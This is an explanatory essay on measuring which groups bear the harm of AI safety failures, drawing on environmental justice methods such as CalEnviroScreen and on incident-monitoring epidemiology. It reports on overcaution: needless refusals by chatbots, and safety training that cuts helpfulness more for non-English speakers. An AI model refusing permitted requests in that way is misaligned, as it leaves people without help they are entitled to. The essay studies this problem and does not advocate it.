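# Measuring who bears the burden when AI systems misbehave

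## What it means to ask who bears the burden

Asking who bears the burden of AI failures means asking how much harm each group of people can expect when AI systems give dangerous answers, refuse safe requests, state falsehoods or make wrong decisions. Developers and evaluators often report safety as a single figure for everyone, such as the share of dangerous requests a model refuses or the share of hateful messages a filter catches. Environmental agencies faced a similar problem with pollution, because a region's air can be clean on average but dirty in one neighbourhood. Some of the methods they developed may carry over to AI.

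An overall failure rate can fall even when one group of users sees no improvement. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 messages to which a bad answer would be dangerous, 900 from speakers of language A and 100 from speakers of language B. It answers badly 10% of the time in A and 30% of the time in B, which makes 90 + 30 = 120 failures, or 12% overall. The developer retrains the model, and the rate in A falls to 4% while the rate in B stays at 30%. Now there are 36 + 30 = 66 failures, or 6.6%, and the developer can truthfully announce that it has nearly halved the failure rate. Speakers of B still send 10% of the messages, but their share of the failures has risen from 25% to 45%. Even if the rate in B had risen to 35%, the overall rate would still have fallen, to 7.1%.

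Even when an average gives each language equal weight, it can improve while results for some languages get worse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested guard models (separate models that judge whether a message or an AI's answer is harmful) on hate speech in eleven languages. For hate speech without slurs or open insults, moving from a small to a larger version of the open model Qwen3Guard cut the miss rate from 15% to 9% in English and from 42% to 19% in Polish. But the rate rose from 50% to 63% in Arabic and from 72% to 77% in Hindi written in Latin script. The plain average of the eleven rates still fell, from about 33% to 24%.

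With some 140 hateful test messages per language, the two increases could be noise. The lack of progress in Arabic and romanised Hindi is harder to dismiss. On a score for telling hateful messages from harmless look-alikes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average for the other nine languages rose from 0.65 with the small model to 0.81 with the larger one, but Arabic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 and romanised Hindi stayed at 0.54. However, Qwen3Guard's makers built it to judge requests to a chatbot, so this test was outside its intended use. All three authors also run or advise Tuteliq, a company that develops competing kinds of detection system, though they used public test messages and released their code and outputs.

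### What counts as a safety failure

A safety failure, in the broad sense this question needs, is an AI output or decision that can harm someone, whether or not it does. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, distinguishes in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) between "AI incidents", which lead to actual harm, and "AI hazards", which could. A safety failure may be either. For example, a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine has failed even if the user knows better and ignores it. The definition should not depend on actual harm, because how often failures hurt someone differs between people and has to be measured.

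Needless refusals belong on the list too, even though a refusal looks like the safe option. A parent who asks how much of a medicine is poisonous to a toddler, and is refused, goes without help. A filter that removes a harmless post silences whoever wrote it. Counting only one kind of error can also reverse a comparison. The larger Qwen3Guard missed more hate in romanised Hindi than in any of the other ten languages, but it wrongly flagged only 20% of harmless Hindi messages, against 23% to 31% in the others. Anyone who counted only wrongful flags would conclude that it treated Hindi speakers best.

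The same group can fare worse on both kinds of error, getting less help and less protection than another group. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four language models with copies that lacked the trained habit of refusing. It used harmless questions that sound risky, and another AI model judged which answer was more helpful. In most of the non-English cases, safety training reduced helpfulness more than it did for English speakers and also gave users less protection. Some of the loss in helpfulness came from refusals, and some from answers that complied but held less usable information.

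Failures also reach people in different ways. The risk-assessment framework *AI Harmonics* (2025) separates users, who are harmed while knowingly interacting with a system, from subjects, such as patients, students, delivery drivers and immigrants, whom a system targets although they have little or no control over it or access to its data. A user who gets a bad answer can often rephrase the question or try another product, but someone whose benefit claim is rejected by a system usually can't, and may not know that a system was involved. Failures therefore need to be counted per use for users and per decision for subjects, even though a single failure can harm both groups. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex that produced racist and pro-violence replies. These harmed the people who read them and also members of the groups they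 attacked, who may never have used the chatbot.

Counting only users would miss many of the people harmed. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most publicly reported incidents with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, harmed people who were not interacting with the system. Press reports are a poor sample of all failures, so this proportion is weak evidence of how often failures in general harm non-users.

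### The parts of a burden

A group's burden is the harm its members can expect from AI failures, which depends on how often the failures happen, how severe they are, and whether anyone remedies them. For example, when a welfare agency uses an AI system to flag claims as possible fraud, a group bears more of the burden if its members are wrongly flagged more often, suffer more harm when flagged, or are less likely to have the mistake corrected.

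Exposure is how often people use an AI system or have one make decisions about them. A family on benefits may go through the fraud check every month, while a salaried lawyer never does. The failure rate is the number of safety failures per use or per decision, here the share of checks that end in a wrong flag or some other error. The next part is the chance that a failure causes harm, since some wrong flags lead only to an extra form and others stop a payment. The severity of the harm also varies. Two weeks without the payment is a nuisance to a claimant with savings but may mean eviction for one without. The chance of harm and its severity together make up vulnerability, which depends on a person's circumstances as well as on the error. The last part is the share of harm that nobody puts right. It depends on recourse, the practical means a person has of getting someone to notice the error,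 reverse it and pay compensation. A right of appeal, for example, is of little use to a claimant who cannot read the letter announcing it.

Earlier work also splits risk into parts, including most of these. Safety engineers commonly define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces this definition to an international standard and applies it to AI. The definition works for judging whether a product is too dangerous, but by itself it does not distinguish one group from another. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) is a closer precedent. It adopts a model from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change with four determinants of risk: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. In that model, "response" also includes preventive measures, so recourse covers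 only part of it.

Definitions of exposure and vulnerability vary across the literature. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines vulnerability as exposure plus sensitivity. Its experts typically rated AI developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, but mainly because of lawsuits, lost reputation and regulators, rather than the direct harms that fall on end users and others. Keeping exposure and vulnerability separate is more useful here because the remedies differ. An agency can reduce exposure by switching off the fraud check, while reducing vulnerability takes something like an emergency payment during the appeal.

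The parts are multiplied together, so a gap in one of them does not settle who is worse off. If the chatbot's failure rate is three times as high for speakers of B as for speakers of A, but speakers of B use it a fifth as often, the average speaker of B meets 0.6 times as many failures as the average speaker of A. If each of those failures is also twice as likely to do harm, perhaps because fewer speakers of B have a doctor to check the answer with, the average speaker of B meets 1.2 times as many harmful failures and is worse off again, even without counting differences in severity or correction. Two groups with identical failure rates can also carry very different burdens.

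People may use a system rarely because it serves them badly, and their burden will then look small if it is measured partly by exposure. A low burden in this sense doesn't prove good service, because it leaves out the help that people never got.

### Where environmental justice came from

Environmental justice is the movement and field of study that deals with the unequal distribution of pollution and of the power to decide about it. According to a U.S. Department of Energy history, the movement's exact start is unclear because local groups had separately complained about unwanted land uses for decades. A landfill in Warren County, North Carolina, turned those complaints into a national movement.

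According to NCpedia's *PCB Protests*, in the summer of 1978 the Ward Transformer Company paid truckers to illegally dump liquid containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, at night along some 240 miles of country roads. That December, the state bought land for a landfill to hold the contaminated soil from a Warren County farmer in financial distress. The water table there was about ten feet down, and most people in the county drank from wells. The county had the highest percentage of Black residents in the state and was one of its poorest. When the trucks came in September 1982, protesters tried to stop them and the police arrested around 500 people. The state filled the landfill anyway, and the site was detoxified only later.

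Two members of Congress then asked the US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, who lived near such places. GAO's *Siting of Hazardous Waste Landfills* (1983) covered the four hazardous waste landfills in eight southeastern states that were not attached to a factory. Black residents were the majority in three of the four communities, and at least 26% of the population in each of the four was below the poverty level. The auditors noted that they had not determined who lived there when the sites opened or how the communities compared with others in the state. They also had not determined whether the landfills posed any risk to their neighbours, so they had evidence about exposure, as defined above, but none about harm.

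Four sites are a small sample, but the United Church of Christ's *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987) examined the whole country. The average minority share of the population was 12% in communities without a commercial hazardous waste facility, 24% in those with one, and 38% in those with two or more or with one of the five largest landfills. Race was the most significant variable tested, ahead of socio-economic status, and remained so after controls for urbanisation and region.

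Later evidence was less uniform. GAO's *Hazardous and Nonhazardous Waste* (1995) found that fewer than half of the municipal landfills it examined had a higher share of minority or low-income people living within a mile than the rest of the county had. The results of ten earlier studies of various waste facilities also conflicted. Household rubbish is not hazardous waste, so this does not overturn the 1987 result, but it shows how much the answer depends on which sources of harm a study includes and which groups it compares. A study of AI failures has to make the same choices.

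Counting one kind of site at a time also misses how different sources of harm add up. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Community Guide to Cumulative Impacts* (2024) points out that US environmental rules consider each chemical or facility in isolation, while people live with many at once. Cumulative impacts are the combined effect of many sources of harm on people who differ in how well they can withstand it, so an assessment considers conditions such as poor housing and lack of affordable health care as well as pollution. California's CalEnviroScreen, which scores neighbourhoods, is a well-known attempt at this.

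### Distribution, recognition and participation

Activists in Warren County objected to how the state chose the site for the waste, as well as to its location. According to GAO, the state evaluated over 90 locations and was left with two that it considered essentially equivalent, one in Warren County and one in Chatham County. The Chatham site was public land, and the county would not sell it. Federal law on PCB disposal did not require public participation, but the state chose to hold a hearing in Warren County in January 1979 to inform residents of the choice it had already made.

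Schlosberg (2004), in *Reconceiving Environmental Justice*, argues that environmental justice movements ask about three things: who gets the environmental risk (distribution), whose identity and experience count (recognition), and who takes part in the decisions (participation). Drawing on the philosophers Iris Young and Nancy Fraser, Schlosberg holds that looking at distribution alone is not enough because it leaves out the causes of bad distributions. Members of groups that society does not respect tend to have no part in decisions, and both the lack of respect and the exclusion help produce the unequal distribution of risk.

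Some liberal theorists, including David Miller according to Schlosberg, reply that recognition is not a separate concern because a fair distribution already presupposes equal respect for everyone. Schlosberg answers that theorists can assume equal respect even where a real society fails to provide it, and that without it the fair distribution will never come about.

For measurement, at least, Schlosberg has the stronger argument. The five parts of burden deal with distribution, but somebody must first decide what counts as a failure. Sabadin and colleagues recount a 2019 experiment by Maarten Sap and others, in which people labelled tweets as offensive or not. Annotators who learned that a tweet was probably in African American English were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The same filter, run on the same tweets, would thus have a different error rate depending on whose reading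 set the standard. Choosing that standard is a problem of recognition, and it arises before any burden can be calculated. Participation is not part of the calculation at all, since an estimate of burden can inform a decision to adopt a fraud-detection system but does not give claimants a say in it.

### The limits of the comparison

The burden at issue here comes from the outputs and decisions of AI systems. It does not include the effects of data centres, which use power and water and can pollute their surroundings, though the people who live near them may have an ordinary environmental justice claim. It also excludes the "systemic environmental risks" described in *Expert Assessment* (2025), meaning large-scale damage to climate, biodiversity and freshwater that comes more from AI's spread through the economy than from its own use of resources.

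Applying cumulative-impact methods to that burden is still largely a proposal. In *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, Rakova and Dobbe (2023) described their environmental justice audit for algorithms as the first of its kind, and knew of no studies that had examined what environmental justice concerns imply for AI impact assessment. Researchers do measure some of the parts, especially failure rates by language, and those measurements remain valid whether or not the larger method works. Multiplying all five parts together is a proposal, which the chatbot figures above only illustrate.

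The analogy is also imperfect because AI failures are not tied to a place. A census can establish who lives within a mile of contaminated soil, but who is affected by an AI failure depends on people's language, income and dealings with institutions. Anyone comparing burdens therefore has to identify the affected groups without relying on location.

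## How environmental agencies score cumulative burden

Environmental agencies score cumulative burden by combining measures of pollution with measures of how badly it is likely to harm the people exposed to it. The most developed American example is CalEnviroScreen, which California has published since 2013 and uses to decide which neighbourhoods get priority for certain public funding. It is a composite index, a single score that combines several rescaled and weighted indicators. California released the fifth version in July 2026 with its formula, data sources and a worked example, so outsiders can recalculate the scores and challenge them.

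### What single-pollutant assessment misses

Rules that limit each pollutant separately can miss a heavy total load. Suppose a town's drinking water contains six contaminants, each at 40% of its legal limit. The water passes all six tests. The *CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Technical Report* (August, Bangia and colleagues, 2026) describes a drinking water indicator that instead divides most contaminants' concentrations by half the legal limit and adds up the results, which gives this town 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. A town with one contaminant at 90% of its limit would get only 1.8. The sum is crude because it ignores whether the contaminants damage the same organ.

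Such tests also don't measure how vulnerable the residents are. In California, polluting facilities are often in low-income communities that already face other threats to their health. *Methodological Considerations in Screening for Cumulative Environmental Health Impacts*, which describes a pilot study for the California tool, calls this combination "double jeopardy".

### From 23 indicators to one score

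CalEnviroScreen covers about 9,100 census tracts, areas that typically have 2,500 to 8,000 residents. The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), the California agency that builds the tool, gives each tract a value on 23 indicators. No statewide data exist on what people breathe in or swallow, so OEHHA uses stand-ins such as traffic volume and pounds of pesticide applied.

For each indicator, OEHHA ranks the tracts and replaces the raw value with a percentile, the percentage of tracts that have a lower value. A tract without the hazard, such as one with no hazardous waste sites nearby, gets zero and stays out of the ranking. OEHHA then averages the percentiles within four components. The first two describe pollution and the last two describe the population:

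| Component | Indicators | Average in the example tract |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | Ozone, fine particles, children's lead risk from housing, diesel soot, drinking water contaminants, pesticide use, toxic releases from facilities, traffic | 64.57 |
| Environmental effects | Cleanup sites, groundwater threats, hazardous waste, impaired waters, small air toxic sites, solid waste | 40.96 |
| Sensitive populations | Asthma, cardiovascular disease, diabetes, low birth weight | 88.54 |
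| Socioeconomic factors | Low education, housing costs, linguistic isolation, poverty, unemployment | 81.27 |

Environmental effects get half the weight of exposures, because they record that pollution is present in an area and not that people come into contact with it. OEHHA divides each pair's average by the highest value in the state and multiplies by 10, so that pollution burden and population characteristics each run from 0 to 10. The final score is one times the other:

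Pollution burden = 10 × [(exposures + 0.5 × environmental effects) ÷ 1.5] ÷ state maximum

Population characteristics = 10 × [(sensitive populations + socioeconomic factors) ÷ 2] ÷ state maximum

Score = pollution burden × population characteristics

August and colleagues work through the score for a tract in Parlier, southeast of Fresno. The tract is in the 15th percentile for traffic and the 25th for diesel soot, so an inspector who looked only at vehicle fumes would find little wrong. But it is in the 86th percentile for ozone, the 95th for pesticide use and above the 99th for drinking water contaminants. Its weighted pollution average is (64.57 + 20.48) ÷ 1.5 = 56.70. Dividing that by the highest average in the state, 82.39, and multiplying by 10 gives a pollution burden of 6.88.

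The population average is (88.54 + 81.27) ÷ 2 = 84.91. Dividing this by the state maximum of 96.71 and multiplying by 10 gives a population score of 8.78. (The published table misprints the sum of the two components as 169.29 instead of 169.81, but the later figures are right.) The final score is 6.88 × 8.78 = 60.41, which is in the top 5% of the state. A tract with the same pollution and a population score of 4 would get 27.5.

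### Why multiply, and why use ranks

OEHHA gives three reasons for multiplying the two halves instead of adding them. The first is medical evidence that poverty and ill health amplify the damage from pollution. In a study of postmenopausal women, the association between long-term exposure to particles and cardiovascular disease was 50% stronger in poorer neighbourhoods. The second is that risk assessors already multiply by safety factors, because some people, such as children, may be ten times as sensitive as others to some chemicals. The third is that emergency planners commonly score risk as threat times vulnerability, partly because multiplication spreads the scores out more than addition.

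Multiplying the pollution and population scores favours tracts where both are high. A tract with 9 for pollution and 1 for population scores 9, while a tract with 5 and 5 scores 25, although both pairs add up to 10. The medical evidence supports such an interaction but doesn't establish its size. Raising a tract's population score from 4 to 8 doubles the effect of pollution on its overall score, much more than the 50% in the study of women. Daouda and Gould (2026), in *Encoding Justice with Data*, compared ten government indices in the United States and found that six multiply, three add, and one uses cutoffs.

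The main arguments for ranks are that they are simple and work with weak data. August and colleagues argue that percentiles are easy to explain and suit every indicator, however its values are distributed. Ranks also need less precise data, because OEHHA needs to know only which tract is worse, not by how much. And they keep one extreme reading from outweighing consistently high values on many indicators, the pattern a cumulative score is supposed to find.

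Percentile ranking discards the size of the differences between tracts. Pesticide use in the Parlier tract, about 3,050 pounds per square mile, is already in the 95th percentile. If it tripled, its percentile would rise by less than 5 points, and the average of the eight exposure percentiles would rise by at most about 0.6. If pollution halved in every California tract, no tract's rank or score would change. A score of 60 also doesn't mean twice the harm of a score of 30. Daouda and Gould note that ranks are poorly suited to judging whether conditions in a place exceed a health standard.

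### How modelling choices move money

The California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA) uses the score to designate "disadvantaged communities", mainly the tracts in the top 25%. Under state law, a quarter of the money that polluting companies pay into a greenhouse gas fund is reserved for these communities. A tract that just misses the cutoff therefore loses access to a good deal of funding, and small choices in the formula can determine which tracts miss it.

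Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023), in *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, recalculated version 4.0 with other plausible health measures and other ways of rescaling and combining the data. They found that 16.1% of all tracts could gain or lose designation, a large share given that only 25% receive it. Replacing percentiles with z-scores, which measure distance from the average in standard deviations, changed 5.3% of designations on its own. A tract at the cutoff could move by 44 percentile ranks depending on these choices, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th percentile. The tool is therefore better at identifying the worst-off tracts than at sorting those near the cutoff.

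Huynh and colleagues also estimated from 2017 to 2021 funding records that designation increased a tract's funding by 104% (confidence interval 62% to 145%). Over four years, the increase came to $2.08 billion for 2,007 tracts. The journal version of the paper, *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (2024), gives the same estimates. Under one alternative formula, another 400 tracts would have qualified and received about $632 million more. The researchers also found that deliberately tuning the formula could shift its results by up to 39% in favour of one political party, or 34% against it.

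Huynh and colleagues' main remedy is to accept designations from more than one version of the screening tool. CalEPA already did this in 2022 by letting tracts from the 2017 list keep their status, and the researchers estimate that this made designations about 41% less sensitive to modelling choices. Adding their own alternative as a third version raised the reduction to 71%. The drawback is that more tracts share the same money, though the researchers estimate that one additional version would increase the number of tracts by only 10%.

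August and colleagues accept that the score is sensitive to how OEHHA combines the data and which indicators it uses, but reply that public input, transparency and reproducibility help prevent misuse. This answers the worry about manipulation better than the one about instability. Outsiders can spot a rigged formula more easily when it is public, but a tract just below the funding cutoff still loses funding.

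### Leaving race out of the formula

CalEnviroScreen's first version included an indicator for race and ethnicity. OEHHA removed it later in 2013 so that public bodies with legal limits on considering race could use the tool. None of the 23 current indicators measures race, but New York's index includes it.

The case for including race is that discrimination may make people more vulnerable than their income and health records show. The objection is largely practical, since a score that many agencies cannot lawfully use won't direct much money to anyone. Leaving race out doesn't make the results racially neutral. *A multivariate analysis of CalEnviroScreen* (Greenfield, Rajan and McKone, 2017) cites earlier work in which the tool's developers found strong racial disparities.

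When the formula excludes race, the choice of other indicators still affects which racial groups benefit. Low birth weight disproportionately affects Black infants. Huynh and colleagues found that adding further health measures, such as cancer, would reduce its influence, and tracts with large Black populations would lose their designation. Version 5.0 has since added diabetes, which reduces low birth weight from a third of its component to a quarter. The tool measures asthma by emergency room visits, which undercount people who seldom use emergency rooms. Replacing them with survey data on chronic lung disease led to the designation of more tracts where at least 30% of residents were born abroad.

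### The dispute over San Francisco

In the January 2026 draft of version 5.0, six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin were in the top 25%. CalMatters (2026) reported that all six had dropped out by the final version in July. Local groups objected that the neighbourhoods had seen no environmental improvement and would now lose money. State officials attributed the changes to newer data and corrections.

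According to August and colleagues, the corrections fixed real errors in the draft, which had omitted some diesel emissions from off-road equipment and had incomplete addresses for about 200 hazardous waste generators. The draft had also underestimated fine particles near air monitors by using the median of their readings instead of the mean. Since the scores are relative, a correction that raises some tracts' scores can push other tracts below the cutoff even if their own data stay the same.

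Benjamin Huynh, the critique's lead author, told CalMatters that composite indicators are meant for exploring data, not making decisions. Huynh also noted that the tool ignores indoor air quality, for which San Francisco has data but the state as a whole does not. Amy Gilson, an OEHHA spokesperson, replied that the current model supports broad applicability, transparency and fairness. Gilson also called the corrections' effect on some Bay Area tracts' scores "very minor". That may well be true, but a tract close to the cutoff can lose its designation because of a very minor change.

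A tract's score can also improve because its population changes. The score for a tract in Hunters Point, an area of San Francisco with a contaminated former naval shipyard, fell sharply between version 4.0 and the draft of 5.0. OEHHA's *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026) notes that the tract's population had doubled and that wealthier people had probably moved into new housing there. It acknowledges that longer-term residents may have seen no improvement in their daily environment. Similarly, an AI system's overall failure rate can fall without any benefit to one group of users.

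Across the state, 183 tracts (about 2%) moved by more than 30 percentile points between versions 4.0 and 5.0. OEHHA now marks tracts with large drops on its map and advises users to look at local evidence. CalEPA has also proposed a broader definition of disadvantaged communities, which would include tracts in the top 5% for pollution alone and some that qualified under the previous version. Brightline Defense, a San Francisco advocacy group, wants the main cutoff widened to the top 35%.

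### Whether the score tracks disease

The dispute is harder to settle because there is no true value of burden to check the score against. Researchers have, however, compared the tool's contents with records of illness.

Greenfield and colleagues compared the 17 environmental and socioeconomic indicators in version 3.0 with hospitalisation rates for 14 diseases in about 1,600 zip code areas. They left out the tool's own three health indicators because including them would have made the test partly circular. Together with the share of residents over 65, the indicators explained about half of the variation in hospitalisation. Age accounted for much of this; without it, the figure fell from 0.51 to 0.27. With age included, removing the main pollution measure lowered the figure only to 0.48, and removing the two socioeconomic measures lowered it to 0.44.

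The researchers concluded that CalEnviroScreen is suitable for screening. The result supports its choice of indicators more strongly than its formula. A correlation between areas cannot show that pollution caused the illness, and the researchers didn't test whether multiplying predicts disease better than adding. They also found that pesticide use had almost no correlation with the overall score (0.05), because heavily farmed places tend to have less traffic and industry. Parlier scores high because it has many other burdens as well, but a farming community whose main problem is pesticides could easily go unnoticed.

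*Environmental pollution and social factors as contributors to preterm birth* tested version 2.0 in Fresno County. According to *Methods in Public Health Environmental Justice Research*, a review of work from 2018 to 2021, the pollution burden score was associated with a higher risk of preterm birth. This association is a second, more specific sign that the pollution half measures something relevant to health.

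Agencies that act on a valid score may still fail to reduce inequality. Daouda and Gould describe a 2023 simulation in which Wang and others used a federal index to decide where to cut emissions. The simulated cuts could fail to narrow racial gaps in exposure to fine particles, and in some cases widened them, because nobody had designed the index for that purpose.

### What the tool must not be used for

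OEHHA sets stricter limits on the tool's use than some of its critics do. August and colleagues write that it "should not be used to assess the effects of a proposed action". It also should not be used to predict changes in burden or to compare conditions before and after a decision. Each version is a snapshot, and the data, definitions and methods change between versions, so a change in a tract's score does not establish a trend.

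If a company wants to build a warehouse in Parlier, the score can show that residents already carry a heavy burden, but not how much the warehouse's trucks would add. Estimating that takes a separate study, even in states whose laws let agencies refuse permits in overburdened areas. The tool also can't detect differences within a tract or replace a health risk assessment for a particular pollutant.

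### The federal retreat since 2025

Until 2025, US federal policy was moving towards these methods. In November 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a framework for using cumulative impacts in policymaking and asked for comments. Ellickson writes in *Unfinished Business* that the Trump administration has not responded to any of the comments.

The reversal began on 20 and 21 January 2025, when President Trump issued executive orders revoking three earlier orders on environmental justice (Congressional Research Service, *Trump Administration Environmental-Justice-Related Executive Orders*). On 5 February, EPA removed its national mapping tool, EJScreen, from its website, along with the data and technical documents, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. In March, EPA announced that it would close its environmental justice arm (EPA 2025).

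The federal retreat from environmental justice has continued in 2026. In July, Bogardus (2026) reported in *Trump EPA to toss environmental justice FOIA rule* that the agency would rescind a freedom-of-information rule linked to environmental justice. In August, EPA sent another rule for review. Bogardus (2026) reported in *EPA to trim environmental justice rules* that this rule might end the agency's analysis of "disparate impacts" when it distributes federal relief. People outside the agency have preserved some of the methods. Public Environmental Data Partners' *Reimagining A New Future For Environmental Justice Tools* (2026) describes how the group rebuilt the federal tools and held workshops with communities about what should replace them.

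The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have published two reports that set standards for this work. *Constructing Valid Geospatial Tools for Environmental Justice* (2024) recommends that developers check an index both statistically and with the communities it describes. EPA requested the second, *State of the Science and the Future of Cumulative Impact Assessment*, under President Biden, and it came out on 9 October 2025. It proposes a five-step process in which affected communities take part throughout and the last step is to monitor and evaluate the decisions agencies carry out. It also recommends that assessors distinguish stressors, which undermine health, from resources, which promote it.

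The committee tried the process on eight cases, including the train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, and the replacement of lead pipes. The process is broader than CalEnviroScreen, which only scores burdens. According to the National Academies, EPA told them on 14 November 2025 to end all work on the project, so the prepublication version became the final one. These federal decisions determine whether US agencies will use the methods, not whether the methods are sound.

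### What carries over to AI failures

CalEnviroScreen measures a hazard separately from the vulnerability of the people it reaches. This is the feature most worth borrowing for AI, because it lets the same failure rate count for more where people have less protection. Publishing the data and method behind the scores is also worth copying. Residents' complaints about Hunters Point led OEHHA to find the missing diesel emissions and a large waste generator that it had left out because of a wrong address. An AI developer or public agency that published its failure rates by group, along with its weights and formula, would give the people affected a similar chance to find mistakes. Such an index for AI is still a proposal, but anyone building one should also calculate several plausible versions and report which groups change rank.

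Percentile ranks are a worse fit because a group's burden depends on how much harm it suffers. Ranks can help decide which language's speakers get help first, but they can't show whether that group suffers twice as much harm as another or twenty times as much. AI evaluators also have less need for ranks when measuring failure rates. OEHHA must infer exposure from traffic counts and pesticide records, whereas an evaluator can ask a chatbot the same questions in two languages and count the bad answers.

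Scoring burden by place doesn't transfer to AI, since people can be exposed to AI without living near it. Two neighbours may use different chatbots in different languages, and only one of them may have a welfare claim that an AI system checks.

AI hazards also change much faster than environmental ones. Versions 4.0 and 5.0 of CalEnviroScreen came out five years apart, and the newer one uses drinking water data from as far back as 2014. Such old data is tolerable because motorways and contaminated soil mostly stay where they are. AI developers can replace a model within months, and the replacement may be worse for some groups, as the larger Qwen3Guard may have been for hate speech in Arabic. Evaluators would need to rerun the same test at each release and report failure rates rather than ranks, since ranks wouldn't show whether every group had improved. Vulnerability changes more slowly,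 so they could update that half of the calculation less often.

OEHHA's warning about proposed actions also applies to AI. A city considering an AI system for benefit claims could use a burden index to see which claimants are already heavily burdened. The city would still have to test the system to find out how it would affect them.

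## Who uses AI, who is subject to it, and whose harms get recorded

Nobody keeps a complete record of AI failures, so researchers often rely on databases of news reports. The number of reports depends on how much people use a system, how often a use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report the harm, so it is not a measure of risk. Suppose people in country A use a chatbot a million times, it fails once in 1,000 uses, and journalists cover one failure in 100. That makes 1,000 failures and 10 reports. People in country B use it 200,000 times, it fails five times in 1,000 uses, and journalists cover one failure in 1,000. Country B also has 1,000 failures, and each use there is five times as risky, but the database has only one report from it.

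*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate these factors. The method comes from epidemiology, which also has to work with incomplete reports about populations of unknown size.

### Separating harm from exposure

The analyst first writes a monitoring question that specifies who or what is at risk, what gives the harm an opportunity to occur, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For self-driving cars, Mengesha and colleagues ask how many incidents involving injury or property damage occur per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year. To write such a question, the analyst must state what to count and what to divide it by.

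The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Harm is the total number of the events in question, and exposure is the number of opportunities for them, such as miles driven or conversations held. Four tiers rank the evidence:

- **Tier 1:** the analyst reads the number from an authoritative source, such as the crash reports that US regulators require.
- **Tier 2:** no complete source exists, so the analyst combines partial ones, for example census data on age with a survey about scams. Incident databases supply a minimum.
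- **Tier 3:** experts give a plausible range.
- **Tier 4:** the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, and the analyst abstains.

Mengesha and colleagues count abstention as a finding, because people otherwise tend to assume that missing data means no harm occurred. The result is only as certain as the weaker of the two estimates.

Dividing harm by exposure gives harm per exposure. When the event in question is a safety failure, this is the failure rate. The two trends together give one of four trajectories:

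| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is too uncertain to determine, the question is unclassifiable. The labels describe only the direction of change, so a "mitigating" risk can still harm more people every year.

Self-driving cars show why it matters to divide incident counts by miles driven. Reported incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million, so incidents per million miles fell from around 9.4 to 5.4.

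The method compares periods because a steady reporting bias then cancels out. If a database captures one failure in 1,000 in both years, the ratio between the years is right even though both totals are far too low. But the bias may not be steady. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, notes that public attention to AI increases reporting, while incidents that have become routine attract less coverage. It says underreporting is probably by far the stronger effect.

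There is even less reason to expect the bias to cancel in comparisons between groups. If journalists cover one failure in 100 among English speakers and one in 1,000 among Hausa speakers, the ratio of the two counts is wrong by a factor of ten. An analyst can use the method to follow each group over time, but not to compare the groups' totals.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case study concerns US users who talk to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues count the safety failures, which are conversations in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

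No source counts such conversations, so the researchers built a tier 2 estimate, mostly from figures about ChatGPT. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. From ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users in the United States, they estimated that US chatbot users grew from 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI's tests suggested that about 60% of answers in such conversations were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as newer models replaced older ones. The failure rates in the last row follow from the other two:

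| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Safety failures | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Failure rate | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

(The paper prints the last step as 3/1.7 = 0.55. The fraction is upside down, but the result is about right.)

Failures increased while the failure rate fell, so the trajectory is classified as mitigating. When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, the probability was 58.6% that the trajectory was mitigating, 31.6% that it was unclassifiable and 9.8% that it was escalating.

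Raw incident counts are much more alarming. Matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a volunteer-run collection, and from 8 to 77 in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news reports automatically. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, the OECD count fell to one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The raw counts rose six- to tenfold even though the risk per conversation had probably fallen by almost half.

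The yearly totals also obscure a reversal, in which the weekly number of failures rose and then fell back to roughly where it started. Based on the same inputs, about 51,000 US users a week had such conversations in January 2024, and 60% of them, or about 31,000, got a bad answer. In December 2025, about 365,000 users a week had them, and 8%, or about 29,000, got a bad answer. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier misses reversals within a period.

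The inputs are rough. OpenAI measured the share of bad answers on deliberately challenging conversations, so the figure probably overstates the failure rate in ordinary ones. This matters more for the level than for the trend.

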